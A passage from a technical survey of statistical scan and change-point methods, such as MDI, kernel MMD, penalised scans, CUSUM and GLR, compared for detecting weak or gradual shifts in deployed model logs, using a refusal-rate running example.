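| Weak mean shift (0.5 to 1 unit) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Larger swings | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Faster swings | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Per-step methods were good enough for strong shifts but almost useless for weak ones, where the Gaussian version of MDI did at least four times as well. The density version of MDI searched the same windows but barely beat the per-step methods, so the search alone does not explain the improvement. The Gaussian version also models the correlation between successive steps, and without time-delay embedding it did no better than the per-step methods in the 2018 experiments. The test was small, with 20 series for each type of change, and did not include CUSUM or any other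 running monitor. The results therefore support scanning rather than per-step monitoring for weak shifts, but do not show whether a running monitor would have done as well.

The 2018 paper repeated the comparison on 1,100 series with 1,900 changed intervals. The Gaussian version's average precision was nearly four times that of the best per-step method. Multiplying by $2m$ made no improvement across the series as a whole, but it doubled the raw score's poor precision on weak shifts and on series with five separate shifts, the cases most like a subtle change in a long log.

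MDI did less well on data that its developers had not designed. *Is It Worth It?* (Rewicki, Denzler and Niebling, 2023), co-written by one of MDI's creators, Denzler, compared six methods on the UCR Anomaly Archive, a collection of 250 medical, industrial and other series with one anomaly in each. MDI's top result was at or near the anomaly in 47% of the series, the best rate of the six. A method that isolates single unusual points did so in 3%. MDI found all 23 of the anomalies made by adding noise, but like the other methods it usually failed on reversed or time-shifted segments, which contain normal values in an abnormal order. Two of the three accuracy measures got worse when Rewicki and colleagues allowed only one fixed window length, and improved when they set the permitted lengths to within 25% of the anomaly's true length, which an operator seldom knows in advance.

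Barz and colleagues also tried MDI on text. They took 33,334 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament and replaced five passages of 10 to 50 sentences with their German versions. They represented each sentence with 27 numbers, which were its average word length and its count of each letter. The top five windows were the five German passages, with boundaries off by 1.4 sentences on average. The next five were mostly tables and lists. This shows that a divergence scan can locate a passage in a long text, but the change was easy to detect, since a language detector that looked at one sentence at a time would also have found the German.

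### Kernel distances for embeddings

Barz and colleagues used a single covariance matrix for the whole text because, even with only 27 numbers per sentence, each window had too little data to estimate its own. Embeddings are much longer, and one with 768 numbers has 295,296 variances and covariances, far more than 10,000 answers could determine. The usual alternative is a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two items. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

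The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{within window}} + \overline{k}_{\text{within baseline}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{between the two}}$$

If the window and the baseline come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. The result is positive if the answers in the window resemble each other more than they resemble the baseline. The calculation does not require fitting a distribution.

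*Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) turns this into a scan. The method compares the latest $B$ steps with several baseline blocks of the same size, averages the results, and repeats this for every $B$ up to a maximum. Short windows are again the noisiest. Without a change, the average has an expected value of zero at every window length, but its standard deviation is about 21 times larger for a window of 10 steps than for one of 200. The method therefore divides each average by its standard deviation before taking the largest.

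One test used 200 steps with 20 normally distributed scores each, and the mean of every score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation halfway through. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the kernel scan detected the change in 71% of runs, compared with 18% for a scan based on Hotelling's $T^2$ and 3% for a Gaussian likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio did badly because it had to estimate covariance matrices from very few steps near the ends of the series. The kernel scan also had the advantage of separate baseline data, which the other two lacked. In another test, a single score kept its mean and variance but changed from a normal distribution to one with heavier tails. The kernel scan detected this in 44% of runs and the others in no more than 4%.

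Li and colleagues' method considers only windows that end at the latest step, so it suits lasting changes. Song and Chen (2022), in *Practical and Powerful Kernel-Based Change-Point Detection*, also provide a version for temporary changes, where both ends of the window can move. They found that MMD loses power when the mean and the variance change together. In high dimensions, widely scattered new points can be closer to the old data than to each other, so their average similarity to each other falls below their average similarity to the old data, which cancels much of the signal. Song and Chen therefore measure separately how far the average similarity within each group departs from its expected value. In simulations of a lasting change in both mean and variance, with 200 steps of 1,000 scores each, their statistic detected 78% of the changes, compared with 1% for an earlier kernel method.

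Researchers have applied kernel methods to text embeddings to find where the topic changes. *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* (2025) tests such a method on text generated by GPT-4.1, using three embedding models. *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings* (2026) proves that such a method locates the boundaries more accurately as the text gets longer, even if nearby sentences depend on each other. The 2025 paper notes that its theory does not cover cosine similarity, the most common way to compare embeddings. Used as a kernel, cosine similarity detects only changes in the average embedding, so it would miss answers that became more varied around the same average.

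Sensitivity to topic is also a drawback when monitoring a model. An answer's embedding depends heavily on what the user asked, so a kernel scan of a deployment log may find a week when many users wanted help with their taxes. The operator can reduce this problem by sending the model a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, or by comparing only answers to similar requests.

### Computing the scores faster

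MDI computes each window's divergence from cumulative sums, the same running totals that speed up the likelihood-ratio scan. It stores running totals of the scores and of their squares. These give the mean and variance inside and outside any window, and the Gaussian formula turns them into a divergence. Each window takes the same amount of computation whether it holds 50 answers or 5,000. Adding up all 10,000 scores again for each of the running example's 50 million windows would take 500 billion additions. With several scores per step, MDI also needs running totals of their products.

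Kernel density estimation has no such exact formula, and the computation time per window grows with the window's length. Kernel methods also compare every pair of steps, so 10,000 answers require 100 million similarities.

For very long series, Barz and colleagues reduce the number of windows with interval proposals. MDI first gives each step an anomaly score, Hotelling's $T^2$, and computes the difference between the scores of the steps before and after it. It marks the steps where this difference is more than 1.5 standard deviations above its average, then runs the full calculation only on windows that start and end at marked steps. On the 1,100 artificial series, this cut the computing time from 216 seconds to 5.2, and the proposals still included 97% of the changed intervals. Accuracy improved for some of the divergences, possibly because the proposals left out distracting windows.

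The proposals rely on single-step scores, which don't reveal a subtle change. Stoop and colleagues note that MDI could therefore miss intervals, but they cite the 2018 results as reassurance. Weak mean shifts made up 600 of the 1,900 changed intervals in those tests. Even if every interval the proposals missed was a weak shift, they still kept about nine in ten of the weak shifts.

If ratings are independent and normally distributed, chance alone marks about 8% of the steps, or one in 13. A stretch of 1,500 answers with slightly lower ratings will therefore have marked steps close to both ends, even if the change itself marks none. In the running example, the marked steps are those with a refusal on exactly one side. There are about 450 of them, which cuts the number of windows to score from 50 million to around 100,000. Some of the remaining windows match the changed stretch almost exactly.

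The method is less reliable when a log contains extreme values. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 ratings lie ten standard deviations from the mean, perhaps because the judge malfunctioned. These outliers raise the threshold so much that only about 50 steps are marked, mostly beside the outliers, with typical gaps of around 300 answers. A changed stretch of 300 answers would then have about a 40% chance of containing no marked step. In that case, the scan could score the stretch only as part of a longer window, in which normal answers dilute the change.

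Evenly spaced boundaries avoid this weakness. Placing one every 13 answers gives about 300,000 windows, as many as the proposals produce from ordinary noise. Every change then starts and ends within seven answers of a boundary.

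## What searching every window gains and costs

It is easiest to tell whether a scan finds changes that a per-step monitor misses when scores are independent and normally distributed around a known mean. Judge ratings might come close to this once the operator subtracts their usual average and divides by their usual standard deviation, so that an ordinary step has an expected score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Real logs fit these assumptions less well, mainly because successive steps depend on each other, so this is a favourable case for every monitor.

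### A small shift over 2,500 steps

Suppose the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations for 2,500 of 10,000 steps. The scores in that stretch should add up to 250 instead of 0, and the standard deviation of their sum is $\sqrt{2500} = 50$. The sum is therefore five standard deviations above normal. In general, a shift of $\delta$ that lasts $w$ steps has a signal strength of $\delta\sqrt{w}$, so a shift a tenth as large must last a hundred times as long to have the same strength.

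A per-step monitor is barely more likely to raise an alarm when this change occurs. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% over 10,000 steps limits each step's false-alarm chance to 5.1 in a million, which puts the threshold at 4.56 standard deviations in either direction. During the shift, the chance that a step crosses the threshold rises to 5.7 in a million, which raises the probability of at least one alarm anywhere in the log from 5.0% to 5.1%. Watching only for high scores raises it to 5.7%. The shift would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations, thirteen times as large, for the two-sided monitor to raise an alarm in 80% of such logs.

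Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, simulated changes of the same strength with random lengths. The plain scan, which uses one threshold for windows of every length, detected 74% of them, and a size-adjusted version detected 97%. So the scan finds a change that a per-step monitor has practically no chance of finding, though a running monitor such as CUSUM might do much better than the per-step one.

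The plain scan searches 50 million windows, but its 74% detection rate is only slightly higher than that of a simpler test that needs no search. If the operator knows the normal mean, they can check whether the sum of all 10,000 scores is too high. In this example, the change raises the expected sum by 2.5 standard deviations, which a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 71% of the time.

Per-step thresholds are suited to changes that affect very few steps. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies tests that look for a few shifted values among many without using their order. A test on the single largest value is optimal only if the number of shifted values is at most about the fourth root of the total, or 10 out of 10,000. Once the number reaches the square root of the total, here 100, a test on the sum of squares is essentially optimal.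 But in the example the shift adds only 25 to a sum of squares whose standard deviation is 141. The change is detectable because the shifted steps are next to each other, and only a method that uses the order of the log can benefit from that.

The scan is less likely than a per-step monitor to detect a very short change, because searching every window requires a higher threshold. Walther and Perry (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, give the plain scan's threshold for 10,000 steps as 4.71, if it looks only for high scores and has a 10% chance of a false alarm. A per-step monitor under the same conditions has a threshold of 4.25. A single step with an expected score of 5 would exceed the monitor's threshold 77% of the time and the scan's 61% of the time.

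### Why the plain scan favours short windows

The plain scan's main weakness is that it applies the same threshold to windows of every length. A log of 10,000 steps contains 10,000 separate one-step windows, and the highest of $n$ independent normal scores tends to be close to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or 4.3 here. Only four windows of 2,500 steps fit in the log without overlapping. There are thousands of other windows of that length, but each shares most of its data with its neighbours and has nearly the same score. The highest score among all windows of length $w$ therefore behaves roughly like the highest of $n/w$ independent scores, and is close to $\sqrt{2\ln(n/w)}$, which is 1.7 for 2,500 steps. Very short windows set the threshold, and long windows have to reach it too.

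Chan and Walther turned this argument into theorems about very long logs. No test can reliably detect a short change unless its signal strength exceeds

$$\sqrt{2\ln\frac{n}{w}}$$

by some margin, while the plain scan needs a strength of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ whatever the length of the change. The two are about equal only for the shortest changes. For a change of 100 steps in a log of 10,000, the plain scan's requirement is $\sqrt2$ times the best possible one. If the change takes up a fixed share of the log, the ratio keeps growing as the log gets longer.

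Chan and Walther also simulated logs of 10,000 steps with a change of strength 4, so longer changes had smaller shifts. The table gives the share of changes each method detected when its chance of a false alarm was 5%. The figures for the per-step monitor and the overall mean follow from the normal distribution, and the rest come from Chan and Walther.

| Length of change | Shift in standard deviations | Per-step monitor | Mean of the whole log | Plain scan | Penalised scan | Average likelihood ratio |
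|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 5% | 7% | 38% | 37% | 28% |
| 500 | 0.18 | 5% | 15% | 41% | 61% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 5% | 24% | 43% | 72% | 72% |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 5% | 52% | 42% | 84% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 5% | 81% | 39% | 89% | 91% |

The plain scan's power stayed between 38% and 45% at every length tested. Longer changes are no easier for it to detect, even though they have far fewer possible positions. For changes of 2,500 steps or more, the scan does worse than the overall mean.

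In the simulations with random lengths, the plain scan needed a strength of 5 to detect 74% of changes, and the penalised scan needed 3.5. Strength grows with the square root of length, so a shift of a given size would have to last about twice as long for the plain scan to detect it as often as the penalised scan.

Rivera and Walther found the same pattern for changes in the rate of events as for normal scores, with both 10,000 and a million observations, in *Optimal detection of a jump in the intensity of a Poisson process* (2012). The pattern appeared even though they had excluded the shortest windows, which helps the plain scan.

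### Thresholds that depend on length

The penalised scan subtracts from each window's score the maximum that chance would be expected to produce at that length. If $z_W$ is the window's sum in standard deviations, the scan statistic becomes

$$\max_W\left(|z_W| - \sqrt{2\ln\frac{en}{w}}\right)$$

where $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm. In a log of 10,000 steps, the penalty is 4.5 for a single step and 2.2 for a window of 2,500. The operator then simulates normal logs to find one threshold for the penalised scores.

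With the penalty, the changed stretch in the running example scores well above three refusals in a row. For data such as refusal flags, *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2022) recommends replacing $z_W$ with the square root of twice the log likelihood ratio, because its chance fluctuations are close to those of a normal score. Against a forecast of 2%, this gives 4.88 for the changed stretch and 4.85 for the three refusals. The penalty reduces these scores to 2.5 and 0.6.

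A scan can use lower thresholds for long windows without raising those for short windows much, while keeping the total false-alarm rate the same. Walther calls the exchange "nearly a 'free lunch'". The plain scan's maximum already comes mostly from short windows, so the thresholds for long windows can drop a good deal before those windows add many false alarms.

The blocked scan reaches a similar result without a formula for the penalty. It groups windows whose lengths are within a factor of two of each other and gives each group its own threshold, found by simulation or by shuffling the log. The operator decides how to divide the total false-alarm rate among the groups. Chan and Walther's version gives the largest share to the longest windows. It detected 41% of the 100-step changes in their test and 86% of the 5,000-step ones. The blocked scan is probably the most practical choice for refusal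 flags and other scores that are far from normally distributed, because the simulated or shuffled logs already reflect the shape of the distribution.

Averaging is another way to combine the windows. The average likelihood ratio is

$$A = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_W e^{z_W^2/2}$$

and an unusually high average is evidence of a change somewhere. A long change raises the likelihood ratio of a great many windows, since every window that overlaps it substantially will also score high, and these all add to the average. A short change raises the ratio of only a few windows, and dividing by $n^2$ dilutes them. In theory, the average therefore needs $\sqrt2$ times the best possible strength for short changes. In the simulation the loss was modest, with 28% power at 100 steps compared with the plain scan's 38%. Averaging over a well-chosen subset of windows raised this to 36%. The average does not by itself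 point to a window, though, so an operator who wants to know when the behaviour changed still has to look for the highest score.

### Optimal in theory, worse at 10,000 steps

Walther and Perry found that the penalised scan does clearly worse than the plain scan on the shortest changes, although in theory it is optimal for changes of every length. In a log of 1,000 steps, a single step has to score 5.09 for the penalised scan to flag it, compared with 4.14 for the plain scan. The plain scan's threshold does not reach 5.09 until the log has somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

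The penalty overcompensates because it is set as if the highest score at each length always stayed close to its expected value. That is roughly true of the highest of 10,000 scores, but the highest of four varies a lot from one log to the next. Long windows therefore often exceed their penalty by chance, which raises the threshold for all penalised scores, including those of short windows.

This problem cannot be detected from the theory. Walther and Perry prove that, for sufficiently short changes, a plain scan that is reliable in the limit of infinitely long logs stays reliable in that limit when any constant, even 100, is added to its threshold. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, reports a similar failure for tests that combine many p-values. Two tests were optimal in theory, but their power differed by more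 than the gain from 100 times as much data.

Walther and Perry therefore compare methods by the smallest change each can detect 80% of the time. They offer three repairs, all of which give up some power on the longest changes:

- The Sharpnack-Arias-Castro calibration multiplies $en/w$ in the penalty by $(1+\ln w)^2$. The penalty for a single step stays at 4.5, but the penalty for 2,500 steps rises from 2.2 to 3.7, so long windows no longer push up the threshold as much.
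- Their version of the blocked scan reverses Chan and Walther's order and gives the largest share of the false-alarm rate to the shortest windows.
- The Bonferroni scan searches a small set of windows and divides the false-alarm rate among them, which makes simulation unnecessary.

The table converts some of their results for 10,000 steps into signal strengths. Each method tests only for high scores and has a 10% chance of a false alarm.

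| Length of change | Plain scan | Penalised scan | Sharpnack-Arias-Castro | Bonferroni scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The repairs make sense if short changes matter most, which Walther and Perry say is typical of applications. Someone looking for drift in a model's behaviour usually cares more about long changes. For a change of 1,000 steps, the original penalised scan is still the best of the four by a wide margin. Under the Sharpnack-Arias-Castro calibration, a shift of the same size would have to last about 40% longer to be detected. An operator who already runs a per-step monitor for sudden spikes could reasonably keep the original penalty.

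A more serious problem arises when scores are not normally distributed. In *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem*, Köhne and Mies (2025) consider a score that is usually exactly zero and occasionally comes from a wide normal distribution, much like an activation that rarely fires. As the log gets longer, the penalised maximum grows without limit even though nothing has changed, so a threshold calculated for normal scores produces false alarms. They propose dividing each window's score by $\sqrt{\ln(en/w)}$ instead of subtracting a penalty. The resulting threshold is approximately correct for long logs even when the exact score distribution is unknown, provided the false-alarm rate is set low enough and extreme values are about as rare as under some normal distribution.

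This protection makes short changes harder to detect. In simulations with normal scores, a single-step change needed a strength of about 8.4 to be detected, compared with 6.7 for the penalised scan and 5.6 for the plain scan. A 1,000-step change needed 4.1, compared with 4.0 for the penalised scan and 5.0 for the plain scan, so the protection adds very little to the strength needed for long changes.

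### Searching fewer windows

A scan does not have to score all 50 million windows to get these results. If a window of 1,500 steps has been scored, moving its ends by a step or two changes almost nothing. Long windows can therefore start and end on a coarse grid, while short ones need a fine grid. In the set that Walther and Perry use, windows between $2^\ell$ and $2^{\ell+1}$ steps long start and end at multiples of

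$$d_\ell = \left\lceil \frac{2^\ell}{\sqrt{2\ln(en/2^\ell)}} \right\rceil$$

In a log of 10,000 steps, requiring windows of 1,024 to 2,047 steps to start and end at multiples of 400 reduces their number from 8.7 million to 66. Wherever a 1,500-step change falls, the best of these 66 windows keeps at least 89% of its signal strength. The whole set, which also includes shorter windows, has about 103,000 windows of up to 2,047 steps instead of 18 million, and nearly all of them are short.

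Searching the smaller set of windows has about the same power as the full search, and sometimes slightly more, because fewer windows mean a lower threshold. It saves much more time on long logs, since the number of windows grows only a little faster than the log. Chan and Walther, who use a somewhat larger set, took hours to compute thresholds for the average likelihood ratio in a log of a million steps, and they estimate that the full version would have taken hundreds of days.

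With so few windows, even the crude Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, works well. Walther and Perry split the rate among groups of windows of similar length, with shares proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from the shortest group to the longest, then divide each share equally among the windows in the group. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the score threshold is 4.9 for windows of fewer than 16 steps and 3.8 for windows of 1,024 to 2,047 steps, compared with 4.7 for both in the plain scan.

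In the running example, the Bonferroni scan detects the changed stretch, which the plain scan misses. The closest window in the reduced set runs from answer 6,001 to answer 7,600 and should contain 62 refusals. Against a forecast refusal rate of 2%, it scores 4.75, above its group's threshold of 4.0 at the stricter 5% level.

### How well a flat window detects a drift

All the scans so far treat a change as a step up to a constant level, followed by a step down, but a drift builds gradually. *Fully Functional Weighted Testing for Abrupt and Gradual Location Changes* (2026) points out that a test designed for an abrupt change will still detect a gradual one given enough data, but may not have the best power. The loss of power can be calculated exactly for a straight ramp.

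Suppose the expected score rises in a straight line from 0 to $\delta$ over $T$ steps, and the operator knows that the normal mean is 0. A flat window that leaves out the first fraction $a$ of the ramp covers $(1-a)T$ steps. Their expected sum is $\delta T(1-a^2)/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-a)T}$, so the signal strength is

$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{T}}{2}\,(1+a)\sqrt{1-a}$$

Leaving out the early steps loses a little signal but removes more noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2(1-a) = 1+a$, so $a = 1/3$. The best flat window covers the last two thirds of the ramp, and its strength is $0.544\,\delta\sqrt{T}$.

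Weighting each step by its expected shift gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any weighting, $\delta\sqrt{T/3}$, or $0.577\,\delta\sqrt{T}$. The flat window keeps $2\sqrt2/3$, or about 94%, of that ratio, so a ramp of the same height must last one eighth longer to be as visible with the flat window as with the best weighting. The window's exact starting point hardly matters. A window over the last half of the ramp keeps 92%, and one over the whole ramp keeps 87%.

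Astronomers found almost the same number for a different shape. Searches for pulsars, which are stars that emit regular radio pulses, commonly use flat windows because the pulse's shape is unknown. *Optimal periodicity searching* (2020) calculates that the best flat window recovers 94.3% of the signal-to-noise ratio of a bell-shaped pulse, and *A Coherent Harmonic Summing Pulsar Search Code* (2026) still uses flat windows of increasing width for this reason.

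If a drift in a log begins at step 7,501 and reaches 0.2 standard deviations at step 10,000, the best flat window covers the last 1,667 steps and has a strength of 5.4 out of a possible 5.8. The mean of the whole log has a strength of only 2.5, and a per-step monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm 5.2% of the time. If the drift instead began at the first step and reached 0.1, the overall mean would have a strength of 5.0 and the operator would not need a scan. These figures all depend on a baseline from before the drift.

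A scan could also fit a sloping line inside each window. Rakib, Ashton and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics*, show how to fit lines and curves in roughly the time a flat scan takes, as long as the curves are simple and the windows have a maximum length. The gain is doubtful for a plain ramp, because a line has a slope as well as a height and so also fits noise better. This raises the 5% cut-off for a single window from 1.96 to 2.45 standard deviations, which is slightly more than the ramp in the example gains from the better fit. How a test weights the data can matter more than whether it assumes the right shape. In *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025), a test built for a linear change was run on data with exactly that kind of change, and in some cases one set of weights gave it more than twice the power of another.

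Rakib and colleagues designed their method to find faults in radio telescope data, where the normal signal can drift. They fit the same kind of curve to the data inside the window, to the data outside it and, for the no-change model, to the whole series. An operator using straight lines could find a temporary fault on top of a steady trend. But if the logged model's behaviour drifted steadily throughout the log, a single line would fit all of it, and the scan would treat the drift as normal.

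## Running monitors that accumulate evidence

Running monitors such as CUSUM and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) are stronger alternatives to a scan than per-step monitors are. Xie recommends using them on deployed language models and responding to each alarm with recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature.

### How CUSUM works

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. The operator chooses two distributions in advance, $f_0$ for normal scores and $f_1$ for the change to be detected. Each new score $x_t$ then contributes its log likelihood ratio, $r_t = \ln\left(f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)\right)$. In the form used by Zheng (2011), in *On Development and Performance Evaluation of Some Biosurveillance Methods*, the running total starts at zero and follows the rule

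$$C_t = \max(0,\,C_{t-1}) + r_t$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the total falls below zero, the next step starts from zero, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later change.

Suppose the operator of the running example tunes CUSUM to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4%. A refusal then adds 0.693 to the total and any other answer subtracts 0.021, so one refusal outweighs about 33 other answers. On average, the total falls by 0.0063 per answer at the normal rate of 2% and rises by 0.0079 per answer at 4%.

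By standard approximations, a threshold of 6.9 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in 10,000 unchanged answers, or an average run length of about 200,000 answers. Ten refusals in a row would reach the threshold, as would 20 within about 360 answers or 40 within about 1,050. This monitor detects the 1,500-answer stretch in roughly nine logs out of ten. If the 4% rate persisted, the mean detection delay would be about 720 answers. The per-step monitor on blocks of 100 answers did far worse, with 52% power and a mean delay of 2,100 answers, despite having a higher chance of a false alarm (9%).

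CUSUM can also detect a gradual drift. For normally distributed scores and a tuned shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, each step adds $\delta(x_t - \delta/2)$ to the total, so the total starts to rise on average once the drift passes half the tuned shift. The drift in the earlier example began at step 7,501 and reached 0.2 standard deviations at step 10,000. If the operator tunes CUSUM to a shift of 0.13, the expected total starts to rise at about step 8,333, where the best flat window also begins, and passes the 5% threshold of about 7.3 near step 9,500.

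### How a moving average works

EWMA updates an average at every step:

$$E_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$$

The newest score has weight $\alpha$, the one before it $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on. The average therefore works like a window with a gradual cutoff and a length that depends on $\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.001$, about half the weight is on the latest 700 answers. By the end of the changed stretch, the average refusal rate should rise from 2% to nearly 3.6%, which is five standard deviations above normal. An analyst who knew the exact window would get 5.5 standard deviations. But Zheng reports that values of $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.3 are common, and these are much too large for refusal flags. At 0.05, half the weight is on the latest 14 answers, and the changed stretch raises the average by less than one standard deviation.

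### CUSUM is a scan for one size of change

CUSUM never lists any windows, but its total at step $t$ is the highest score of any window that ends there:

$$C_t = \max_{1\le j\le t}\ \sum_{i=j}^{t} r_i$$

To see why, consider the windows that end at step $t$. One contains only that step and scores $r_t$. Each of the others extends a window that ended at step $t-1$, and the highest score among these is $C_{t-1}+r_t$. The larger of the two scores is $r_t + \max(0, C_{t-1})$, which is the CUSUM rule.

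Every window ends at some step, so the highest CUSUM total in a log is the highest score of any window, which makes it a scan statistic. In the running example, CUSUM searches all 50 million windows with 10,000 updates. *A CUSUM framework for detection of space–time disease clusters using scan statistics* (Sonesson, 2007) makes the same connection for disease maps by fitting previously proposed space-time scans into a general CUSUM framework. These scans differ in such things as the regions they search and the size of increase they look for.

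When the temporary change ends, the expected total is about 11.9, and it takes about 1,900 normal answers to fall back to zero. An operator who checks only the current total at answer 10,000 will probably see nothing unusual. But the later answers do not lower the total's earlier peak, so if the operator keeps the whole history, CUSUM loses no more evidence to those answers than a scan does.

Fixing the size of the change in advance also makes short windows much less of a problem. Three refusals in a row score 11.7 if the scan can fit any refusal rate, because it then fits a rate of 100%. Under CUSUM they score only 2.1, because three refusals in a row are still unlikely at a rate of 4%. CUSUM can therefore use a threshold of 6.9 and detect a stretch that the plain scan misses. For windows as long as that stretch, the Bonferroni scan's threshold corresponds to a log likelihood ratio of about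 8.0, so it loses little sensitivity here by searching over all change sizes.

### What a full scan can add

The main advantage of a full scan is that the operator does not have to guess the size of the change. If the operator tunes CUSUM to a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 10%, the total rises on average only when the rate is above 5%, so it tends to fall during the 4% stretch. A full scan avoids this problem because it fits the refusal rate separately in each window.

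A wrong guess also affects where CUSUM places the change. Its best window starts just after the total was last at or below zero and ends at the peak. This window is a reasonable estimate of the changed stretch when the tuning is right, but with the tuning at 10% it would probably be a short chance cluster of refusals. In live use, an alarm at answer 6,720 also can't show that the change will last until answer 7,500.

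CUSUM and a full scan also differ in their thresholds. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* notes that operators usually set a CUSUM threshold by its average run length. An average run length of 10,000 answers corresponds to a threshold of only about 4.0, which gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a log of 10,000 answers. CUSUM can instead use a threshold based on the family-wise error rate, but a full scan can also use a different threshold for each window length.

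CUSUM needs a known normal rate, and a small error in that rate can make false alarms much more common. If the operator sets it to 2% when the true rate is 2.3%, the average run length falls from about 200,000 answers to about 32,000, and the chance of a false alarm in 10,000 answers rises from 5% to about 27%. Some scans, such as Kulldorff's, avoid this error because they do not need a known normal rate. However, CUSUM's shortcut does not work for Kulldorff's scan, because the scan's baseline changes with every window.

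### Searching over change sizes in live monitoring

The generalised likelihood-ratio (GLR) monitor searches over change sizes as well as starting points. At each step it scores every window that ends there, using the change size that fits the window best. For normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its value is

$$G_t = \max_{1\le w\le t}\ \frac{\left(x_{t-w+1}+\dots+x_t\right)^2}{2w}$$

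The GLR monitor is the live version of a plain scan against a forecast, and its highest value over a log equals that scan's statistic. It has no one-step update like CUSUM's, so operators usually search only recent steps.

Wallenstein and Naus apply such a monitor to weekly US reports of brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in *Scan Statistics for Temporal Surveillance for Biologic Terrorism*. Weeks 19 to 21 of 2002 had 5, 5 and 9 cases, a total of 19, compared with 5.18 expected from earlier years. This three-week window scored 10.88, whereas fewer than 1% of 100,000 simulated years without an outbreak had a three-week window that scored above 5.94. They designed the method for abrupt rises and suggest that CUSUM-like methods might do better on gradual ones.

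Zheng compared GLR with other monitors on simulated counts that averaged ten per step. The table gives the mean number of steps each monitor took to detect a lasting increase. All had an average run length of about 1,500 steps, except the per-step monitor, which had 1,411.

| Increase in standard deviations | Per-step monitor | CUSUM tuned to 0.5 | CUSUM tuned to 2.5 | EWMA, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | GLR |
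|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 552 | 103 | 381 | 118 | 117 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 31 | 114 | 34 | 37 |
| 1 | 62 | 12 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Well-tuned running monitors detected the small increases several times faster than the per-step monitor. GLR was close to the best method at every size of increase. When the true increase was 0.5, GLR took about 20% longer than a CUSUM tuned to 0.5, but a third as long as one tuned to 2.5. Zheng also averaged the delays under each of eight assumptions about how often each size of increase occurs. GLR had the shortest average delay under all eight, although its lead over the best CUSUM was sometimes only 1%.

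The simulation also included a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that compares each count with seven recent ones. It took 1,562 steps on average to detect an increase of half a standard deviation, no faster than it raised false alarms when there was no increase. This happened because the higher counts soon became part of its moving baseline.

Searching over change sizes reduces the chance of detection more for rare events such as refusals, because short chance clusters raise the threshold, as they do for the plain scan. A GLR monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm has only about an even chance of detecting the changed stretch, unless the operator sets a minimum window length or size-adjusted thresholds. In *Early Detection of a Change in Poisson Rate After Accounting for Population Size Effects*, Mei, Han and Tsui (2011) proved that GLR methods for counts are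 optimal in the long-run limit, but simpler ad hoc methods sometimes did better in their simulations.

An operator who is unsure of the change size can also run several CUSUMs at once, each tuned to a different size. This takes little computation, but the operator has to set a threshold for each CUSUM and raise the thresholds as more are added to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

### Live comparisons between CUSUM and scans

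Joner, Woodall and Reynolds (2007), in *Detecting a rate increase using a Bernoulli scan statistic*, compared CUSUM with a live scan on independent yes-or-no observations, the same kind of data as refusal flags. They calculated how many observations each method needed to signal an increased rate. CUSUM tended to detect sustained increases better, but the scan was not much worse and was simpler to use.

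The small difference makes sense, because the two methods respond to similar patterns when events are rare. Crowder's *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM* describes CUSUM designs for manufacturing that raise an alarm after two, three or four failures in a moving window, much as a scan with one fixed window length does. With a higher threshold, CUSUM effectively covers many window lengths at once, as in the running example.

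Han, Tsui and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of CUSUM, EWMA, and temporal scan statistics*, ran a similar comparison on simulated counts, with increases that began early or late in the monitoring period. CUSUM and EWMA generally outperformed the scan. CUSUM did better than EWMA on large, late increases, and EWMA did better on small, early ones. *Evaluation of Scan Methods Used in the Monitoring of Public Health Surveillance* (2007) also used counts and found that CUSUM was typically faster than a commonly used scan.

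These studies are good evidence against replacing CUSUM with a scan for detecting a lasting jump as it happens. They don't show which method is better at finding a temporary change in a finished log, where detection speed doesn't matter and the scan can use windows that ended long ago.

### Monitoring as a betting game

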